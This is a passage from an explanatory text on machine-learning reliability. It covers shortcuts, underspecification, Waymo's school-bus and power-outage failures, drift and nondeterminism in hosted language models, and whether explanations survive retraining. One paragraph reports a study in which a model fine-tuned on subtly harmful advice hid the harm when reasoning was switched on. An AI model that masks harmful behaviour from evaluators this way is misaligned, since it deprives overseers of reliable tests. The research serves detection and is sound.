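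The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but as a single weight that people could set to zero or make positive. The researchers could have repaired the neural networks too, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

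That worry was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 14,199 of the patients using a model that draws a separate graph for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph also showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was zero, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. If a hospital began to enter normal heart rates, the model would receive values absent from its training data.

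In a later talk, Caruana (2022) said the original pneumonia model was correct for actuarial use but needed repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually get, but a doctor deciding whether to give that care needs to know how likely the patient is to die without it.

### Shortcuts

A model can also rely on a pattern that has little to do with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In the paper's simplest demonstration, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network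 did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link with position.

At least three rules would have passed the original test: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training pictures fit all three equally well, though people assume that shape is the intended rule. The paper also describes a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and could then guess fairly well from how common pneumonia was there.

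A shortcut may do no harm for a long time. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to distinguish learning a shortcut from failing because of it. After the same training, the shortcut caused failure when its correlation with the right answer turned negative (−0.30) but not when the correlation stayed high (0.70). A hospital could use the X-ray system successfully for years and discover the problem only when it changed its metal tokens.

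### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the pneumonia project, every method that people could interpret had learned the asthma pattern, because it fit the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, in which the data don't determine what a model will learn. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. Those models may treat unusual inputs differently, and the test results give no reason to prefer one over another.

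In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines such things as a model's starting parameters. On ordinary test photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's rank on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its rank on the pixelated ones.

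The team also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random seed. They compared two of these models in detail and found that their calibration was nearly identical on images from the four types of camera used in training but clearly different on images from a fifth. If a clinic asks why its model misjudges images from a new camera when another model trained the same way does not, the answer may be the seed, which explains the difference but gives the clinic no reason to accept the result.

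Using larger models has only partly solved the problem. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of language models trained with different seeds. The larger models' predictions became more alike again late in training, while the smaller models' did not. But the models converged less reliably on rare words than on frequent ones, which matters here because edge cases are also rare.

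Shortcuts have also persisted. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice medical questions with and without their images. On questions from the medical journal JAMA, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both scored just under 85% with images. Without them, Gemini fell to 75% and o3 only to 83%, a difference that was not visible in their original scores. Clinicians agreed that another 175 questions, from a different journal, could not be answered without the image. Guessing would give 20%, but GPT-5 still got 38% right with no image. Its score fell to 20% when all the wrong options were replaced with irrelevant ones, which suggests that it had been using familiar combinations of answers. The older GPT-4o scored only 3% because it mostly refused to answer, although that was arguably the best response to a missing image.

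*MIRAGE* (2026) found the same weakness more widely. In every combination of leading model and test it examined, the model's accuracy without images was greater than the additional accuracy it gained with them. A small text-only model, trained on questions and answers without the images, beat both the leading models and human radiologists on a chest X-ray test. The high scores therefore depend as much on how the tests are built as on what the models can do.

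*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025) found that language models associate particular sentence structures with particular topics, and that this can sometimes override what a prompt means. Having a model write out its reasoning does not necessarily help. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), researchers planted a cue in the training data that always agreed with the right answer. When they later broke that link, models that reasoned step by step often still followed the cue, while a design that hid the cue from the model was much more stable.

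Developers can test on data from outside the training distribution, but the choice of data matters. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compared question-answering datasets used for such tests and found that they differ greatly in how well they reveal shortcuts. Often the same shortcut also works in the new dataset, so a model that relies on it passes again.

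### Why edge cases surface late

Even a good test contains a limited number of cases. If a system fails on a proportion p of cases, the chance that n independent tests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a system that passes 30,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 failures in a million decisions. To bring that limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

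The rule also holds only if the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as deployment cases. If nobody in the lender's test set had recently been on unpaid leave, 30,000 error-free results would not be evidence that the system handles the nurse's case correctly.

Rare failures can become regular when a system is used at scale, as with robotaxis. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week, and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. At that rate, a failure that occurs once in a million miles happens about twice a week. A trial of 100,000 miles would have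 about a 90% chance of missing it.

However, Waymo later traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August 2025, so the portion of the 100 million miles driven before then could not have revealed it.

### Robotaxis and school buses

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

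Keeping out of a bus's way is a sensible rule in most traffic, but here the cars followed it where the law required them to stay still. The report treats the behaviour as a software defect. But the priority rule had existed before without causing this, and the failure required a particular combination of a stopped school bus, the rule and the new predictions. School buses are rare relative to all the miles a robotaxi drives, but they are common on school mornings.

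The first known event took place on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that moving out of the way no longer took precedence over staying stopped. It reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Incidents continued after the fix, and at least one happened in a different way. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. From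 the roadside, this would have looked like the failures of the previous autumn, but this time the car had stopped and a person had given it the wrong answer.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo completed the update. The agency has not yet determined what caused them. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's response that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

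### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes Waymo cars freezing mid-ride and stopping in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. For example, if staff could answer 60 requests a minute and 90 arrived each minute, 300 would be waiting after ten minutes, and a new request would take five minutes to answer.

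Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waiting for an answer at a dark junction is cautious behavior for a single car, but it can block a city when hundreds of cars do it. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, which is difficult to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent. The rule of three also assumes independent cases, and that assumption fails when a power cut puts a whole fleet into the same edge case at once.

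Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised to revise its emergency procedures. Both the diagnosis and the account of the fix come from Waymo itself. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now require some proof that the cars could handle an earthquake (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

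### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Waymo's confirmation requests are an example of a common safeguard, where a system refers difficult cases to a person. An out-of-distribution detector does this by scoring how much each input differs from the training data and flagging those above a cut-off. According to *A 6 or a 9?* (2025), a developer can build one by training a model to pick up more general features than its task requires, or by training it with additional examples labelled as outliers. The paper also notes that such detectors may not cover the whole range of the data, and that it can be hard to explain why an input was unusual.

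False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose 100 cases in a million are edge cases, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff would then receive about 10,000 ordinary cases along with the 90 edge cases, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged cases would be an edge case. People who keep approving harmless cases may stop looking closely.

Many edge cases also resemble the training data. The nurse's debt ratio of 1.2 and her clean payment record may both be ordinary, and a detector cannot react to her leave because the lender never recorded it. A detector attached to the pneumonia model would have found many asthmatic patients in the training data. The care they would receive after the prediction was unfamiliar, but it was not in their files.

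Another option is to compare several models and treat disagreement as a warning. The image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained offer some support for this. Pairs of them disagreed on 25% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings. But the comparison gives no warning when the data lead every model to the same mistake, as with asthma.

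Comparing several answers from one language model has the same limitation. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models task descriptions that lacked important details. For 50% to 73% of the incomplete descriptions in one set of tasks, depending on the model and test, all ten programs a model wrote behaved identically. In these cases, the programs reflected a single interpretation of the task, and nothing in them indicated that there were others.

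More specific checks can do better. *MIRAGE* describes a system that compares a model's answer about a medical image with, among other things, the answer it gives when there is no image. If the two are the same, the model probably did not use the image. In models that interpret heart scans, the system eliminated such answers without reducing diagnostic accuracy. However, its designers knew which shortcut to look for, while the pneumonia researchers were worried about shortcuts they had not thought of.

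### People fail at edge cases too

Human judgement is also unreliable in unusual situations. Five human drivers passed the same school bus in Austin that January morning. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's statement that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This is the company's own figure, and it does not measure how often either kind of driver passes a stopped school bus, but it is a fair reminder that the human alternative to a flawed system is seldom perfect either. Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, until researchers discovered that they were smelling the paint.

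When a human driver misjudges a school bus, other drivers don't inherit the error, but all 3,067 Waymo vehicles had the same faulty software. Shared software is also much faster to correct. Waymo updated its fleet in 12 days, far less time than it would take to change the habits of every driver in Austin.

People can also use information that nobody planned for. A loan officer who hears about the nurse's leave can take it into account, but the formula has no input for it. A language model could read a letter from her explaining the gap in her income, though the lender would still have to check whether the model weighted the letter sensibly.

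Investigators also look into a self-driving car's mistake differently from a human driver's. A police officer can ask a driver whether she saw the stop arm, and even a mistaken answer gives the officer something to check. Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school bus failures by analysing a pattern across many journeys. The company then relied on its records of the software running on each car to work out which ones were affected.

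## Updates, hosted models and outputs that cannot be re-run

In January the lender refused the woman a loan because of two numbers, but in October it gave a loan to her neighbour, who had the same two numbers. Drift cannot explain the difference, so the lender's own system must have changed.

Suppose the lender retrained its model over the summer and added a third input, which is 1 for anyone who missed a payment in the past year and 0 for everyone else:

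log-odds of default = −3 + 2 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 0.5 × (missed payments) + 0.8 × (recent missed payment)

The neighbour missed a payment three years ago, so the log-odds are −3 + 1.2 + 0.5 = −1.3, the risk is 21%, and the lender approves the loan. The woman missed hers last November, so her log-odds are −0.5 and her risk is 38%. The lender would refuse her under the new model too, but for a reason that did not exist in January.

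A lender can check for this kind of change by running old applications through its current system and comparing the results with the ones it stored at the time. If the same inputs give different outputs, the system has changed. If the outputs match but the lender is refusing more people than before, its applicants have changed. The check only works if the system gives the same output each time it receives the same input, and many language models do not.

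### Changing anything changes everything

In the new formula, the weight on missed payments fell from 1 to 0.5, although nobody at the lender set out to change it. The new input carries some of the same information, so the fitting procedure divided the weight between the two. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle also covers the learning settings, the selection of data and the point at which training stops, since changing any of these can alter every weight.

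The slogan is too strong for a simple model that nobody retrains. In the lender's January formula, a missed payment adds 1 to the log-odds whatever the debt ratio is. But the model is only a small part of most systems. Sculley and colleagues put machine learning code at 5% or less of a mature system. Most of the rest moves data in and out, and changing that code can also alter decisions.

For example, suppose a credit bureau has always left student loans out of the debts it reports, and the lender fitted its formula to those figures. Then the bureau corrects the omission. A graduate with one missed payment sees her debt ratio rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and her estimated risk from 27% to 35%, so the lender now refuses her. The more accurate data make the lender's estimates worse, because the formula had already allowed for the missing loans. Sculley and colleagues warn about this kind of silent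 correction. The lender could protect itself by keeping a frozen copy of the old data feed until it has tested the new one, but the copy becomes outdated and somebody has to maintain both.

Other parts of a business can also depend on the model. The lender's debt collectors may have started using the risk score to decide whom to phone first, without telling the team that maintains it. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. When the team retrains the model, the order of the collectors' calls changes too, and perhaps nobody in either department knows why.

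Systems built on language models have more parts that can change. Many organisations use a hosted model, sending requests to a provider through an application programming interface (API) and receiving text back. The answer depends on the model's parameters (often called weights) and on the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request. It can also depend on the documents the software retrieves, the tools the model can use, and the server that handles the request and its chips. Any of these can change while the product's name stays the same.

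### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early, much-discussed study of such changes. It compares how the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the same questions. OpenAI offered the versions as separate dated releases, so the study did not uncover a secret update. It calls the differences drift, but here the models changed, whereas with the VA's CAN score the formula stayed fixed and the patients' outcomes changed.

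One of the paper's tasks was to say whether a number is prime. Every number tested in the first draft was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between its March and June versions, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed headlines that said ChatGPT was becoming stupider. They wrote that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so a test of only primes would make a different guess look like a lost skill. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023).

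The revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The critics were right about the June version of GPT-4, which labelled about 99% of the numbers composite. They seem to have been wrong about the March version, at least with the revised paper's prompt, because always answering "prime" would have given an accuracy of only 50%.

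The prompt included a request for step-by-step reasoning. The March version wrote out its steps, using 638 characters on average, and scored 24 points higher than it did without that request. The June version wrote out no steps and answered in about four characters. This is evidence that the model's behaviour had changed, but it does not show that it had lost the ability to do the task. Narayanan and Kapoor found that slightly different prompts could still bring out that ability.

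The coding results are similar. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code. With those marks removed, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. The newer model was better at programming, but its output would have failed nine times out of ten in software that ran it directly.

Averages also hid many changes in individual answers. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only about four points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Anyone trying to explain a particular answer needs to know how many answers changed.

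Some differences would have appeared without any update. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey, 27% of its answers changed between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

### The same request, a different answer

Part of this variation is deliberate. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, then

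P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and a 99.995% chance at a temperature of 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the software always chooses the token with the highest score. The same request should then produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

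(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to register next to such a large number, so it disappears before the subtraction. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

The order of addition could change a decision. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits might compare the token "refuse", which has a score of 101, with "approve", whose score is the sum of 100 and four contributions of 0.4. If the computer adds the contributions to 100 one at a time, it rounds each result down to 100, and "refuse" scores higher. If it adds the contributions together first, it gets 1.6, so the total is 101.6, which rounds to 102, and "approve" scores higher. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

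Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that the order of the additions changes mainly because the server processes users' requests together in batches of varying size. People often blame the many cores of a graphics chip, which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result each time. When a batch is large, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then combine their partial results. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

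The company tested this by setting the temperature to zero and sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). It received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but each new token depends on the ones before it, so a harmless difference early in an answer can lead to larger ones later.

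The company then rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts. The first consistent version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The engineers had made little effort to optimise the consistent version, so the slowdown may shrink. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work to add a deterministic mode.

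### Detecting changes from outside

A customer who wants to know whether a provider has changed a hosted model has to distinguish a real change from this background variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do it with one of the shortest possible requests. They send the letter "x" and ask for a single token in return, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate, so the researchers take several samples at each of two times and calculate

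S = the average, over all tokens, of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

They then shuffle the samples from both times into two random groups, recalculate S, and repeat this many times. If the random groups hardly ever give a gap as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

They tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models, some changed by only a single step of fine-tuning, which is extra training on new examples. The AUC was 0.915, meaning that a changed model produced a larger S than an unchanged one about 92% of the time. Asking 100 algebra questions instead gave an AUC of 0.878, but the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap. The method is more clearly better on cost. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the letter "x" and $332 with the algebra questions.

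The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but those endpoints also changed more often. The paper's figures for monitoring time imply about one change a year for each of them, compared with one every four years at xAI, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it exactly as it is, but hosting companies choose the software and hardware it runs on, and those choices affect the output.

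No outside record confirms most of these changes. The researchers contacted four of the providers; two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and at least one suspected change was probably a superficial difference in how the provider split text into tokens. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned the probabilities that the method requires.

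A later method from some of the same researchers, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), uses only the text of the answers. It relies on "border inputs", requests for which two tokens are almost equally likely to be the model's top choice. To find them, the researchers send random short requests three times each at a temperature of zero and keep those that get more than one answer. The method depends on the same rounding errors that make hosted models hard to re-run. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

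Three samples from a tied request will all be the same by chance a quarter of the time, so using one request would cause many false alarms. The method therefore uses five requests, and the probability that all five show a false change is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. In tests on altered models, it had an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, while the next best method of this type reached 0.61 at the same cost. It does not work everywhere, since a search of 131 commercial endpoints found border inputs for only 78% of them.

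They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who had not read the notice would have kept requesting the old model by name while receiving answers from the new one.

A customer with a trusted copy of the model can compare more directly. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares a provider's answers with those of an authentic copy running locally. It can detect a substitute model or a quantized one, which stores its parameters less precisely to save money. Customers cannot use the test on a model whose weights the provider keeps private.

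These methods can detect that something has changed, but finding out whether the change matters requires measuring the model's behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, in August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by a similar margin. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a difference in testing is a less likely explanation.

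Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, objects that studies like this do not state how small a change they could have detected. Kaplan's method first checks that two samples from the same model show no difference, then measures its sensitivity on models he has altered by known amounts. He fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even if three-quarters of that advice had been harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that earlier tests had missed. Kaplan used only two small models and altered them on purpose, so it is not clear how often this happens in commercial systems.

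### When the provider does not notice

Providers can see far more than their customers, but they also miss changes in their own systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults, none involving a new model, that lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to the distribution of traffic made it far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server.

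The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was an example of entanglement. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most probable token. In August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. That bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on.

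Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks failed. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

An ordinary test could have revealed little at first. If a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, chance alone moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points from one set of questions to another. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of those answers is wrong, the score falls by only 0.6 points. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing on the live system, where routing faults occur.

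Seven months later the company published a similar account. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces another series of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to reduce delays.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour.
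- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers.

Anthropic had announced the first change in the product, but most users kept the new default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The second change affected explanation more directly. Claude can normally see its earlier reasoning and take account of why it made a particular edit. After the bug, it kept working without that information, became repetitive and made odd choices of tool. The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the problem only when they removed the lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

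The API was unaffected, so an outside detector monitoring it would have found nothing wrong. InfoQ (2026) notes that many Anthropic staff were using different builds of the software from the public. One user, Stella Laurenzo, was able to find evidence of the decline because she had kept her session files. She analysed 6,852 of them and reported that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but it largely matches the symptoms she described.

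Both accounts come from the company responsible, and few providers publish anything comparable. They are still useful evidence that a provider with full access can take weeks to explain a change in its own product.

### What it takes to re-run a decision

The lender can easily re-run the woman's January refusal if it kept its records. If a language model had instead read her application and recommended a refusal, the lender could make that decision repeatable in several ways, but each has weaknesses.

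A customer could request a dated version of the model instead of whichever one is current. This protects the customer from announced upgrades, but there is no simple way to confirm that the provider has left the version unchanged. Infrastructure faults can still affect a fixed version, as they did for users of Sonnet 4, and a model that never changes is fully exposed to drift. The version is also available only as long as the provider is willing to run it, since it occupies expensive chips that could serve a newer model. Once the provider retires it, a customer who has only its name cannot re-run anything.

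With an open-weight model, the lender could store the weights itself. Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, which take up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model would require at least six chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The lender could rent the chips, since it might need them for only a few disputes a year. If the model is closed, the lender cannot make a copy and depends on the provider to keep one.

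Besides the weights, the lender would need the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the settings from January, and any outside tool the model used would have to return the same result again. Deterministic software removes the effect of server load, but Thinking Machines Lab notes that results can still vary with the chip type and software version, so an exact repeat several years later might also require old hardware. The extra computing time that deterministic software needs may be acceptable for loan decisions, where a mistake is costly, but it is harder to justify for a chatbot that answers millions of casual questions.

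If an exact repeat is impossible but the model is still available, the lender could run the application 100 times and count the refusals. If there are 97, the refusal was typical of how the system treats her file, and it makes sense to look for reasons there. If there are 55, the system could easily have approved her, and an explanation that mentions only her debts would leave out the role of chance.

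## Whether explanations stay true after data and models change

If a lender's model refused a loan in January, the lender can use that model to explain the refusal later, as long as it can still run it. If the lender kept only its current model, it may be tempted to use that one instead, and the explanation can then be false even if the explanation method works perfectly.

Suppose the summer retraining added no new input and only changed the numbers:

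log-odds of default = −3.2 + 1.5 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 1.2 × (missed payments)

Under the October model, the woman with a debt ratio of 0.6 and one missed payment has log-odds of −1.1, a risk of 25%, so the lender would approve her if she applied again, just as it approves her neighbour. In January her debt ratio added 1.2 to the log-odds and her missed payment added 1. Now the debt ratio adds 0.9 and the missed payment adds 1.2. An employee who ran her old file through the October model would therefore tell her that the missed payment counted most against her, when her debt ratio counted most in the January model used to refuse her.

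### How the two kinds of explanation work

The figures above compare the woman with someone with no debts or missed payments. Many attribution methods instead compare a person with typical cases. A popular method is SHAP, which *DriftGuard* (2026) describes as splitting a prediction into additive contributions from each input. The idea comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds.

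Say the average applicant in January has a debt ratio of 0.3 and 0.5 missed payments. January's formula gives this average applicant a risk of 13.0%, compared with the woman's 31.0%, so there are 18 percentage points to divide between her two inputs. A simplified version of the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the average applicant and change the debt ratio to hers. The risk rises to 21.4%, which is 8.4 points. Then change the missed payments to hers, which adds the other 9.6 points.
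2. Start again in the opposite order. The missed payment now adds 6.8 points and the debt ratio 11.2.
3. Average the two results. The debt ratio gets 9.8 points and the missed payment 8.2.

The order matters because the same step in log-odds changes the risk by different amounts at different starting points. If the lender divides up the log-odds instead of the risk, both orders give 0.6 for the debt ratio and 0.5 for the missed payment. A model with hundreds of inputs has too many orders to try, so the software uses shortcuts. SHAP also usually averages over a sample of real cases, called the background, whereas this example uses one average applicant.

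The choice of background can change the explanation. Suppose the average debt ratio among applicants rises to 0.5 by October. Compared with those applicants, the woman's debt ratio contributes only 0.2 under January's formula, while her missed payment still contributes 0.5. The main factor has switched from her debt ratio to her missed payment, although neither her file nor the formula has changed. Both explanations are correct for their comparison groups, so a lender needs January's background as well as January's model to reproduce January's explanation.

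Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, define a counterfactual explanation formally as the smallest change c to a person's inputs x that alters the decision h:

c = the smallest change for which h(x + c) ≠ h(x)

For the woman in January, c was a cut of 0.03 in her debt ratio. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the method compares a change in debt with a change in missed payments. Many methods also try to change few inputs, or to suggest only combinations that real people have. These aims can conflict, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) finds no single best method. In October the lender could not compute a counterfactual to turn her refusal into an approval, because the new formula already approved her.

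### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity is how accurate an explanation is, while stability is whether explanations stay much the same over time or between similar cases. A lender that told every refused applicant "your debts were too high" would give perfectly stable explanations, but many would be wrong. The woman's attributions changed between January and October because the formula had changed, yet each set was faithful to the formula it explained.

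Stability is easier to measure, since it only requires comparing two explanations. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tests three ways of keeping SHAP explanations stable as the population of borrowers changes. The most consistent method was to keep replacing the background data with recent data, which made the ranking of inputs more similar from year to year. Similar rankings may make explanations easier to follow, but they are not evidence that the explanations describe the model more accurately. Replacing the background data also means that two people with identical files could get different explanations from an unchanged model, because the lender compared them with different borrowers.

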